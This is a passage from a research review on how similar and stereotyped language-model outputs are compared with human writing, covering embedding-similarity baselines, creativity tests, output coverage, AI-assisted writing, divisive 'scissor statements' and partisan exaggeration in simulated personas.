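The argument about the baseline affects every similarity score in the study, while the one about clusters concerns a single example. Schaeffer's team reproduced the low scores for unrelated answers, with a median of 0.11. An unrelated pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same prompt will be more alike than that if they stay on topic, whoever writes them.

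A proposed stricter comparison uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The pairs came from the original answers. For 50 prompts, the answers in each pair came from different clusters of embeddings, and for 15 prompts, the pairs were identified using Claude Fable 5's labels.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
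|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |

The first method is partly circular, since it uses the embeddings both to find the clusters and to measure the similarity. The labels don't have this problem and give nearly the same median. Two different ideas that answer the same prompt therefore typically have a similarity of 0.7. Even a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

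Some of the effect remains. In one of Jiang's tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, which is 1.9 times the share for pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times the share for pairs with different labelled ideas. The 61% came from a sampling setting meant to increase variety, and the ordinary setting gave shares at least as high, so these ratios may be slightly too low. But the 61% covers pairs from the same model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models, so some of the remaining gap could come from each model's own style.

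The stricter baseline might also remove too much. If all models write in a similar register and at a similar length, that shared style raises the measured similarity between answers with different ideas, and the increase becomes part of the baseline. Schaeffer's team found that style alone adds almost nothing when the topics differ. Two answers to different prompts had a median similarity of 0.111 if they came from the same model and 0.109 if they didn't. It is still unclear whether style adds to similarity when the topic is the same.

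The comparison can also be wrong in the other direction, because the baseline includes only pairs with different ideas. In any group of writers, some people will have the same idea, so human answers would probably exceed this baseline too. A ratio of two or three shows that models often repeat ideas, but it does not show whether they do so more than people would.

The two teams agree on the basic measurement. In the new set, the average similarity among a single model's answers was 0.805, which fits the original finding and suggests that newer models haven't fixed the problem.

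Jiang's team revised their paper on 6 October 2026. They kept the same similarity figures but now describe the two groups of time metaphors as visually prominent regions of a two-dimensional plot. They also state that the random pairs are not a matched baseline, and they soften the claim that the remedy has to come from training. All three changes concern points that Schaeffer's team had criticised, but the revision doesn't cite the re-examination, so it isn't a direct reply.

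### What would people have written?

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Models that mostly make the same comparison may have lost variety in training, or they may be accurately reproducing a habit of human writers. Similarity scores computed only on model answers can't distinguish these explanations, and Jiang's team collected no human answers.

A matched baseline would need many people to answer the same prompts under the same instructions, at a similar length. Each answer should come from a different person, since someone who writes 50 metaphors about time will remember the earlier ones and avoid them. Model samples come from separate conversations, so the model can't see its earlier answers.

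People recruited online to provide a human baseline can paste the prompt into a chatbot, and a baseline full of model answers would hide the very difference the study is meant to measure. Schaeffer's team ran a small pilot with three prompts and suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they left the results out. They recommend attention checks and some way of verifying where each text came from.

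Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) question the evidence that AI contamination of online surveys is "real and substantial" in *Reply to Westwood*. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, and another used to advise it. Their reply is about surveys, where pasting in a chatbot's text may save less effort than in a writing task.

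Davey and colleagues used human replies from OpenAssistant2, an existing collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote the replies, instead of recruiting new participants. They chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, most of which had at least three human answers, and had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times. They used the same embedding model as Jiang's and Schaeffer's teams.

Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two people, a gap of 0.093. Two answers from the same model scored 0.857, which widens the gap to 0.200, but that comparison is less fair because one model answering twice is not equivalent to two people answering once. Schaeffer's team found a similarity of 0.11 for unrelated answers. Two people answering the same prompt exceed that baseline by about 85% as much as two different models do. This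 percentage is rough because the studies used different prompts, but it supports the view that most of the raw similarity comes from sharing a prompt.

The remaining gap is fairly consistent across languages and models. Different models were more alike than different people in 12 of the 13 languages, and less alike in Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 scored above the human average for similarity, and the other eight all included one of two very small models whose output often broke down outside English.

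Length could explain some of the difference, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Davey's team cut every answer to 500 characters and measured again with a different embedding model. The gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers fell only from 0.143 to 0.134, and it also appeared when they compared four-character runs. They didn't repeat these checks for the fairer comparison between different models and different people, so the 0.093 comes from a single embedding model and answers of very unequal length.

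## Are models narrower than human writers?

Creativity tests from psychology ask everyone for the same kind of short list, which avoids much of the length problem in Davey's comparison. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three such tests to 22 models and to 102 people recruited online. The Alternative Uses Task asks for creative uses of an everyday object, such as a fork. Forward Flow starts from a word like "candle" and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each the first that comes to mind after the last. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

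The main comparison used only seven models, one from each developer, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity scores. Originality scores run roughly from 0 to 1. Each similarity score is the cosine between the embeddings of two complete answers.

| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Similarity of two models | Similarity of two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
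| Forward Flow | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Unrelated words | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Judged individually, the models' answers were about as good as people's, slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the third. *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, a meta-analysis of 17 experiments by Biskjaer and de Rooij, similarly found only a small, non-significant advantage for AI. But on all three tests, two models gave much more similar answers than two people did.

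The originality score for alternative uses measures how different in meaning the proposed use is from the object, without comparing it to other test-takers' answers. If all seven models suggested turning a fork into a wind chime, all seven would score well.

The form of the answers accounts for some of the similarity. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the similarity fell to 0.29 for models and 0.15 for people. The gap between models and people halved, from 0.28 to 0.14, but two models' answers were still about twice as similar as two people's.

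They also compared their human sample with data that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common. The earlier participants' answers varied a little more on the alternative uses test and a little less on the other two, so chatbot use among the new recruits probably didn't distort the result much. But the earlier participants scored higher for originality on all three tests, so the models' small lead on two of them may depend on which people they are compared with.

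### Two strangers and one prompt

The seven models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, and listing uses for a fork is very different from writing a story. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) tested newer models on fiction. It used 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and others reply with stories. For each prompt, it included two human stories of 200 to 300 words, each with at least 100 upvotes. The two stories had to be posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the second writer had little time to react to the first. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, then each wrote two stories per prompt.

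Readers saw a reference story and two candidates, all written to the same prompt, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. Two readers judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86% of them. When the reference came from one model and the candidates came from another model and a person, readers chose the model's story 91% of the time. When the reference came from a person, they still chose the model's story over another person's in 16 of 22 judgements, though that is a very small sample.

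To cover all the models, Thennal D K and Hatzel automated the comparison. They used GPT-5 to summarize each story's themes, actions and outcomes, then compared embeddings of the summaries to find which candidate was closer to the reference. This method agreed with the human readers 82% of the time. Across 53,240 triplets, when the reference was a model's story, the human candidate was closer than the model candidate only 9% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. When the reference was a human story, the other human story was closer 31% of the time, where 50% would mean that human and model stories were equally close.

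A person's story usually resembles a model's more than it resembles another person's. This can happen when the model's story is near the average of the human ones. If human stories were points placed at random around a circle, with the model's story at the centre, the model's story would be one radius from every human story, while two human stories would be more than one radius apart two-thirds of the time. The model's story would therefore usually be the closer match, without being very similar to any human story. Thennal D K and Hatzel likewise describe the large models as converging on a "mean" narrative.

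Small models don't fit this picture. A separate test used GPT-5 as the judge and counted only its most confident judgements. The other human story won 7% of the time against the four largest models, 22% against mid-sized open models and 50% against three versions of a small OLMo model. The small model's stories also resembled each other, but they were no closer to human stories than human stories were to one another. Leaving out uncertain judgements probably exaggerates these differences, although the pattern was similar when they were included.

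The people in this study were also unusual because they had picked prompts that appealed to them and were competing for upvotes, which may reward a surprising plot. Someone assigned a prompt might write a more conventional story.

### How predictable is the next sentence?

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) set a higher standard than Reddit by using stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. A model continued each story from a certain point, for exactly as many tokens as the author's next sentence. The same model then scored both continuations by their average surprisal, as in Parikh's census, but using the probability it gave each word given all the preceding text. The author's sentence was typically 2.0 to 3.9 times as surprising as the model's own, depending on the model. Doubling the average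 surprisal squares the typical probability, so if the model's own words had a typical probability of 0.4, the author's would have 0.16.

The method itself produces some of this gap. A model draws its continuation from its own probabilities, so almost any other writer will look surprising by comparison, even an equally conventional one. Sui therefore relies more on a second measure, pointwise mutual information, which captures how much the preceding story helps to predict a sentence by subtracting how probable the sentence would be without it. Every model's own continuation was also more predictable than the author's by this measure. The correction is incomplete, though, because the model also used the preceding story to produce its continuation. Sui reports that a check with a separate model as the scorer supports the design.

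The gap also appears in essays and news. In a test of eight models, human text was 3.1 times as surprising as model text in both creative writing and essays, and 3.3 times in news. The gap was larger for creative writing only on the second measure, at 2.15 compared with about 1.7 for essays and news. So models generally seem to follow the existing text more closely than people do, and somewhat more so in creative writing.

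Unpredictable writing isn't necessarily good, either. Sui scored the passages with a reward model trained on experts' preferences. More surprising continuations tended to score higher, but the average correlation was only 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text.

Each story in this study has only one human continuation, so the results can't show whether ten authors would have continued it in ten different ways.

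### How much of the human range do models reach?

Given a large pool of human answers to one request, researchers can measure the share that a model ever comes close to. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) calls this share coverage and illustrates it with uses for a rope.

| Human answer | Closest model answer |
|---|---|
| Lasso cattle | Lasso cattle |
| Lasso cows and steer | Lasso cattle |
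| Create a swing | Create a swing |
| Wear it as a belt | None |

The model's answers cover three of the four human answers, so its coverage is 3/4. Its third answer, using the rope as a lash, isn't close to anything the people wrote. Two of its three answers are in the human range, so its in-range rate is 2/3. The two figures can differ greatly. A model that answered "lasso cattle" a thousand times would have a perfect in-range rate but cover only half of the human answers.

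With thousands of answers, "close" needs a definition. Yang and colleagues first split the human answers at random into a reference half and a held-out half. They turn every answer into an embedding and keep only the main directions in which the reference answers vary, enough to retain 90% of the variance. For each reference answer, they then measure the distance to its 15th-nearest neighbour among the other reference answers. The median of these distances, ε, becomes the radius within which two answers count as close:

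$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{reference answers with a model answer within }\varepsilon}{\text{all reference answers}}$$

Finally, an equal number of held-out human answers replaces the model's answers to give a human baseline. The baseline is needed because even a second group of people won't cover everything the first group wrote. Yang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 50 random splits.

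The human text consisted of 4,000 uses for a rope, 1,000 lists of ten unrelated words, and 4,000 pieces of Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words from the website Archive of Our Own. Five models produced corresponding text at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0.

| | Rope uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, models at 0.3 | 21% | 22% | 40% |
| Coverage, models at 1.0 | 50% | 55% | 53% |
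| Coverage, held-out people | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| In range, models at 0.3 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| In range, models at 1.0 | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| In range, held-out people | 90% | 93% | 90% |

At temperature 1.0, the models reached about half of the human answers, roughly 60% as many as an equal number of people did. The ratio depends on the radius, but the models fell short of people at every radius tested. Averaged over both temperatures, they reached 21% to 36% as many answers as people did with a much tighter radius, and 76% to 82% as many with a much looser one.

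Raising the temperature widened the coverage but also put more of the models' answers outside the human range. People's answers fell outside that range more often than the models' did, even when the models ran at temperature 1.0. An answer outside the range may be nonsense or inventive, and we can't tell which from its distance alone.

### The answers at the edge

Models fall furthest short of people on unusual answers. Yang and colleagues ranked the reference answers from central to peripheral by their distance from the average answer and from their neighbours. For rope uses, the model with the highest coverage reached 70% as many reference answers as people did overall, but 41% as many among the most peripheral 30%. The highest-coverage model for unrelated words fell from 75% to 24%, and the one for fan fiction fell from 62% to 41%.

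Asking for more answers didn't close the gap between models and humans. When the rope samples grew from 200 to 2,000 answers each, the best model's overall coverage rose from 52% to 70% of the human level. At the edge, its coverage fell from 51% to 41% of the human level, because human coverage there grew faster.

Combining models helped little. Yang and colleagues mixed answers from all five models at both temperatures, keeping the total number the same. The mixture beat the best single model only on unrelated words, by one percentage point. Even when they kept every answer, ten times as many as the people gave, coverage reached just 79% to 89% of the human level. This is good evidence that different models converge on similar answers, since models with different gaps would have filled in more of each other's.

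The fan fiction gives some idea of what the models miss. The best model reached 1,085 of the 2,000 human passages and missed the rest. A character from the books appeared in 89% of the passages it reached and 60% of those it missed. Characters from outside the series appeared in 10% of the reached passages and 19% of the missed ones. The missed passages also had more sentence fragments. Romance, the fans' favourite subject, was equally common in both groups, so the misses can't be explained simply by a lack of romance in the model's output.

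The comparison is also weakest for fan fiction. The model wrote complete short stories to a brief prompt, whereas the human texts were excerpts from work that fans had published for each other. Some of the fragments may reflect that difference. Stories with similar embeddings also don't necessarily share a plot. People and language models checking matched pairs judged the rope uses clearly similar 77% of the time, but found clearly similar events in only 32% of the fan fiction pairs. Coverage of fan fiction plots is therefore probably well below 53%.

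The human baseline could be slightly too high. The rope and fan fiction data don't identify the writers, so one person's answers may fall into both halves and match each other. The word lists mostly avoid this problem because each comes from one participant's complete answer. Human coverage was just as high on those lists.

The choice of models is a more serious limit. All five were open models released in 2024 or early 2025, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The larger ones didn't consistently do better than the smaller ones, but that range is too narrow to predict what a frontier model would do. The stories that Thennal D K and Hatzel collected suggest that larger, newer models are still less varied than people, but don't provide a figure for coverage.

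### Writing with a model's help

People rarely publish a model's answer unchanged, so the variety of finished work also depends on how they use it. In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write short stories. Some wrote alone, some could see one story idea from GPT-4, and some could see up to five. Lee (2026) summarises the results in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean article about research on homogenisation. Raters scored the stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those written alone. The stories in that group were also more alike, by 8.9% of the range of similarity found among the unaided stories, and the increase in the one-idea group was 10.7%.

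de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 19 studies of this kind, with 61 separate results, and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the chance that a randomly chosen score from the AI-assisted group shows more similarity than one from the unaided group is

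$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)=\Phi(0.236)\approx 0.59$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin toss would give 0.50. For comparison, the gap between models and people on Wenger and Kenett's alternative uses test was 2.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to 0.94. The studies measure similarity in different ways, so the contrast is only rough, but people evidently restore much of the variety that the models lack.

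The effect depends on the task. Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, an article on the meta-analysis, that it was strongest when people had to generate ideas for a specific problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A defined problem may make people rely more on the model's first suggestions. The analysis also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and signs that similarity persists after people stop using the tools. Both findings rest on few studies.

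### Paying people to be different

Participants in an online experiment have little reason to stand out, so they may accept the first suggestion they see. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether money changes that. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera with given specifications. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini freely. Separately, half could earn a bonus for being among the most original, and the rest for meeting a standard of technical quality.

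Assisted texts were significantly more alike than unassisted ones in 19 of 28 tests based on embeddings. The chatbot's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the texts people finally submitted. Most assisted writers asked for at least one full draft and then edited it or asked for changes.

Among assisted writers, the originality bonus made the camera pitches significantly more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The stories mostly became more varied too, but not significantly, perhaps because that trial was half the size. Even with the bonus, assisted writers produced less variety than people writing alone. Their work also scored somewhat lower for technical quality.

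The bonus changed how much of the chatbot's text people kept. Jo and Raghavan measured the share of three-word sequences in each pitch that had first appeared in the chatbot's replies. The median was 87% among people paid for quality and 67% among those paid for originality, although both groups put about the same effort into their prompts. In the story trial, people who kept little of the chatbot's text were about as varied as people who had no chatbot. This doesn't prove that keeping less text causes the variety, since people with unusual ideas may find less to use in a chatbot's draft.

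Competition itself may also have had some effect, because the originality bonus was a contest with few winners, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus. Among people writing without a chatbot, the originality bonus increased variety in the pitches on three of seven measures but made little difference to the stories. A human baseline for a tightly specified task therefore depends partly on what participants think they will be rewarded for.

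When people contribute to a story may matter as much as how hard they try. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), each story passed through a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or AI agent handling each of the six stages. Raters found stories from all-AI chains more creative than those from all-human chains, but the AI stories were less varied. When a person handled one kind of stage in an otherwise automated chain, variety increased most if that stage was planning or revising, and much less if it was drafting or reviewing. The variety added by human planning remained after the later AI stages, and planning didn't lower the creativity ratings as human revision did. Each arrangement had only 20 to 30 chains, so the difference between all-human and all-AI writing is better established than the ranking of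 the roles.

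## What do models write when asked for something divisive?

A divisive statement only works if readers react to it in opposite ways. In the LessWrong post *Real Life Sort by Controversial*, a user published a conversation in which they asked ChatGPT for such statements. The post dates from about May 2024, judging by its mention of the "man or bear" debate on Twitter and a comment about the rollout of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It isn't clear which model wrote the answers. The user had the free version of ChatGPT, which one commenter took to be GPT-3.5 and another thought might have been GPT-4o.

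The title comes from *Sort by Controversial*, a short story Scott Alexander published online in October 2018. In it, programmers train a network to predict which comments will be controversial. The network first produces scenarios about US politics, and then the programmers try it on themselves. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, four colleagues argue over a statement about their own software's design. Two think it makes total sense and was the plan all along, while the other two think it is garbage. The narrator is sure the first two have misunderstood a simple question, and one of them decides the narrator is a bad programmer.

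Alexander used the term "scissor statement" for a statement that seems obviously true to some people and obviously false to others. LessWrong's short definition, *Scissors statements*, adds that people must care a lot about whether it is true.

### Ten old arguments

The user first asked ChatGPT to explain the idea. Its summary covered extreme polarisation but left out that the statement looks obvious to both sides. The user then asked for a guide to writing a contentious tweet. ChatGPT recommended choosing a subject people already disagree about, such as politics or religion, and using emotional language.

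When the user asked for scissor statements on social issues, ChatGPT followed its own advice and wrote ten, on climate change, guns, vaccination, gender, abortion, free speech, immigration, billionaires, the police and race. "There is no place for guns in a civilized society" and "Billionaires shouldn't exist" are typical.

Most of the later prompts asked for more emotion or personal detail. When the user asked for a more "triggering" list, ChatGPT changed "Billionaires shouldn't exist" to "Billionaires should not exist". The user then asked it to modify the statements so that the writer would feel pressure to change sides. ChatGPT left the statements unchanged and added friends and relatives to the example tweets. For example, the billionaire became an old school friend. ChatGPT also wrote ten statements for LessWrong's readers, including "Anyone who dismisses AI alignment concerns is recklessly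 endangering humanity", but one reader already agreed with most of them.

Other commenters complained that the list just took a side in well-known controversies, in somewhat obnoxious language. One noticed that the political statements all supported the left-wing position.

Two commenters tried to explain the result. The first blamed RLHF, arguing that raters who aren't thinking hard approve of whatever looks familiar, so models learn to exaggerate an easily recognisable stereotype instead of doing what the user asked. The second thought that models have a "bias toward generic" and give the most generic acceptable answer, even when the question is narrow. This commenter also wondered whether the models of the time were not smart enough to invent a scissor statement.

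The first explanation is about a cause, and it predicts that stereotypes become more common during preference training. The second describes a pattern that could come from any stage of training. One conversation with an unidentified model isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

### What a new dispute would need

A new scissor statement must split readers, must not already be a known dispute, and must look obvious to each side. Meeting any two of these conditions is easier than meeting all three. Gun control splits readers, but it is a known dispute, so nobody who reads "There is no place for guns" expects everyone to agree. A platitude doesn't split readers, because it looks obvious to everyone.

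The second condition is particularly hard for a language model to meet. Training text contains huge numbers of arguments about guns and abortion, which show what people disagree about and how they phrase it, but it has no such record of a dispute nobody has had yet. Unlike ChatGPT, the network in Alexander's story was at least trained specifically on controversy.

Researchers could test all three conditions by showing people a statement and asking whether they agree with it, whether they think most people would agree, and whether they have heard people argue about it before. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked 35 models the first two questions, which suit human readers just as well. The answers for three invented statements, each shown to 200 readers, might look like this.

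| | Known dispute | New scissor statement | Platitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who agree | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Of those, expect most people to agree | 45 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 180 of 190 |
| Of those who disagree, expect most people to disagree | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 1 of 10 |
| Have heard the argument before | 190 of 200 | 15 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

If a share p of readers agrees, the chance that two random readers give different answers is

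$$2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.50, the highest possible value, for the first two statements and 0.095 for the platitude. The last row separates the known dispute from the new one. Memory is unreliable, so researchers would also want to search old online discussions for the same argument.

The third condition depends on how confident each side is that most people share its answer, using the lower of the two figures. That figure is 45% for the known dispute, 80% for the scissor statement and 10% for the platitude. When readers split evenly, the two sides can't both be in the majority, so a high figure means that many people are wrong about what others think. People tend to overestimate how widely others share their opinions on any question, so a scissor statement should score higher than other evenly split statements, not merely above 50%.

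A fourth question could be how much someone who disagreed would annoy readers. Few people quarrel over the nature of qualia, the felt quality of experiences such as seeing red, though one commenter on the LessWrong post suggested it as a topic on which each side finds its own view trivially true.

With 200 readers, the share who agree is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. If researchers test hundreds of statements and keep the best one, they would need to confirm it with new readers, because some statements will look good by luck. To judge a model, they would also need to know how often statements written by people pass the same test.

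Nobody appears to have published such a test on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it's unknown whether current models can write a scissor statement.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides a little evidence on whether models can recognise divisive text. It compared how models and people label texts for research. Models disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided the human coders, so disagreement among models could help find texts that may be divisive. But coders can also disagree because a text is ambiguous, even if none of them finds the answer obvious.

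Replacing the human readers with simulated ones would be risky. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) gives examples in which older models predicted how harmful men and women would find a claim. The researchers expected the false claim that a woman can never have children after an abortion to be divisive, but a Llama model predicted a rating of 6 from both men and women. Amazon's Titan predicted a five-point gap between them on the claim that radio waves can spread all diseases. The researchers picked these examples because they were surprising, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

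### More partisan than the partisans

Researchers have studied a related task, writing in the name of a political group, much more closely. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 real users of X who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to a tweet that the user had also answered, so the two replies could be compared directly. One version of the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The other gave the username, bio and 30 of the user's tweets, but not the leaning.

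The number alone often produced bland replies. When DeepSeek imitated Republicans, about 45% of its replies were pro-Republican with the number and 95% with the tweets. The tweets made partisans easier to recognise, but they also led to partisan replies for users without a clear leaning, for whom the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

Nudo and colleagues measure how consistently a set of replies supports the user's side:

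$$C=1-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\frac{|L-s_k|}{2}$$

Here L is the user's leaning, rounded to −1, 0 or 1, s is the stance of each reply on the same scale, and R is the number of replies. Suppose a Republican writes six pro-Republican replies and four neutral ones. Each neutral reply subtracts half a point, so C is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A model that imitates this user with ten pro-Republican replies scores 1, which is higher but a less accurate imitation. With tweets in the prompt, the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models overshot in this way. The larger Gemini model came closest to the real users' political output.

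The exaggeration is easiest to see in hashtags and emojis. About 4% of the human tweets contained a hashtag and 13% an emoji, whereas over 49% of Mistral's replies contained them. In DeepSeek's replies, hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 were up to 10 to 15 times as frequent as in real posts, and the rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as frequent. These are among the most inflated examples, and a few hashtags, such as #kamalaistheproblem, were slightly rarer than in real posts. A hashtag can also be 15 times as frequent and still be rare, if it appears in, say, 0.1% of real posts and 1.5% of generated ones.

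The models' replies also became more toxic when the prompt included tweets. An automatic classifier rated about 5% of the real users' replies as toxic. The models stayed below that rate when given only a user's political leaning, but Google's models exceeded it when given the tweets. Most models' replies were also more toxic than the typical tweet in the prompt. The models exaggerated both left-leaning and right-leaning users, but they exaggerated right-leaning users more.

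### Real differences, enlarged

Survey answers give a cleaner baseline than tweets because everyone answers the same question. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) used ten questions from a long-running US election survey. Most have a seven-point scale, for example from government health insurance (1) to private insurance (7). Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on each scale. Human respondents and six models then estimated where each party stood.

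The study describes an estimate for Republicans with a single number, γ:

$$\text{estimate}_R=\text{actual}_R+\gamma\,(\text{actual}_R-\text{actual}_D)$$

A γ of zero means the estimate is accurate, and a positive γ means it exaggerates a real difference. The average was 0.44 for people. For models, it ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. If Democrats average 3.5 on a question and Republicans 4.5, the estimate for Republicans would be about 4.9 from people, 5.1 from Llama 3 and 6.2 from GPT-3.5.

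A party's official position may be more extreme than its supporters' average, so some of this exaggeration may not be an error. The human estimates are a useful comparison because people answered the same question about the parties, and they exaggerated less than every model. Results also varied a lot between questions, which the averages don't show. On a second questionnaire, about moral values, the models' γ was lower, between −0.33 and 0.90, but there were no human estimates for comparison.

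These models are old, but newer ones also exaggerate. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each model the profiles of real survey respondents, with details such as age, race, education and political views, and asked it to answer as that person. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers a group label explains:

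$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups}+\text{variation within groups}}$$

Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. The increase was much smaller for most questions, with a median of 3 to 10 percentage points for the US survey, depending on the model and the prompt. The larger models exaggerated this link at least as much as the smallest one.

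A model could produce this result without having learned a stereotype. Suppose 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals agree with a statement, and the groups are equally large. Political views then explain only 4% of the variation in answers. If a model gives each person's most likely answer, every conservative agrees and every liberal disagrees. The model has the right majority in both groups, but it exaggerates the difference between them so much that political views explain 100% of the variation.

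In a second prompt, Chen and colleagues asked for a probability for every possible answer, which helps to test this. The overall mix of answers came much closer to the real one, but political views and other traits still explained too much, so picking the most likely answer is not the whole explanation.

### Too alike within the group

Chen and colleagues call their result a caricature and contrast it with the common worry that models flatten groups. But flattening can mean making different groups too similar or making the members of one group too similar, and the second kind also raises η². If the variation is 1 between groups and 9 within them, η² is 10%. It rises to 64% if the variation between groups grows to 16, or if the variation within groups shrinks to 0.56. A caricature can combine exaggerated differences between groups with reduced variation within them.

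Several studies have found that models show too little variation within demographic groups. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and concluded that the models misportray groups and understate the differences within them. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models describe themselves as members of different groups. The models' descriptions were less varied for Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas than for other ethnic groups, and used more words that set the group apart.

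Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models for 30-word stories about Black and White men and women. They used 200 prompt templates, such as one about a person facing a moral dilemma, and changed only the race and gender. Five of the six models wrote stories about Black people that were more alike than their stories about White people, and five wrote stories about women that were more alike than their stories about men. The exception in each comparison was a different small model.

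Lee and Jeon also checked whether the models were more certain of each next word when writing about some groups. They found no difference by gender in any model and no consistent difference by race. This fits the argument about stories that always end at a wedding. Lee and Jeon suspect the cause is the training data or the models' internal representations of groups, but their experiment only rules out next-word certainty as the explanation.

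### Did the prompts ask for anything better?

Perhaps ChatGPT wrote about guns and billionaires because nobody asked it for a new dispute. The LessWrong user asked for "social issue scissor statements" and a tweet "likely to generate ongoing debate", and a line about gun control meets both requests.

The last prompt did ask for something unusual, namely statements that would challenge some rationalists to grow but seem trite to those who weren't ready for them. One result was "Seeing failure purely as a negative outcome is misguided", which will seem trite to almost anyone. This is slight evidence against the idea that the prompts caused the generic answers, but it's a single attempt at a strange request.

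The studies of partisan text are better tests of whether vague prompts cause caricature. If they do, adding detail should reduce it, but Nudo and colleagues found that giving the model real tweets made the exaggeration worse. Their setup may have encouraged this. They told the model to reply "according to your profile", whereas a real user answering a tweet isn't trying to display a profile. The tweets also all came from a collection about the election, and Nudo's team acknowledge that tweets on other subjects might have given different results.

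Jeoung and colleagues' results further support the idea that the prompts matter. They tried adding "Please give reasons for your answer" to the prompt, and measured stereotyping with a ratio called κ. To calculate it, they find the answer that most distinguishes one party from the other in the model's output. They then work out how many times more often the model gives that answer for that party than for the other, and divide this by the share of that party's real supporters who chose it. If a model gives the answer 20 times as often for Republicans as for Democrats, and 25% of real Republicans chose it, κ is 80.

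On the election survey, the extra sentence cut κ from 69 to 19 for GPT-3.5 and from 115 to 33 for GPT-4. The real answers had a κ of 18. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B were already at about 11 without the extra sentence. At least in the older models, then, some of the exaggeration is default behavior that a simple instruction can reduce.

Lee and Jeon's prompts were equally vague about every group, yet most models wrote more uniform stories about some groups than others. Vagueness could make all the stories more alike, but it doesn't explain that difference.

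The first commenter's explanation also needs evidence that people reward stereotypes. PsyPost's *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* describes a study in which voters rated imitations of politicians as more authentic than the politicians' real answers. The researchers examined some of the imitations that seemed to convey a different message from the original, and in about 26% of those the model had taken an entirely different stance from the politician's. So readers can find a political imitation convincing even when it is wrong. But the politicians used phrases like "I think" more often than the model did, so voters may have been responding to the model's confidence rather than to a stereotype.

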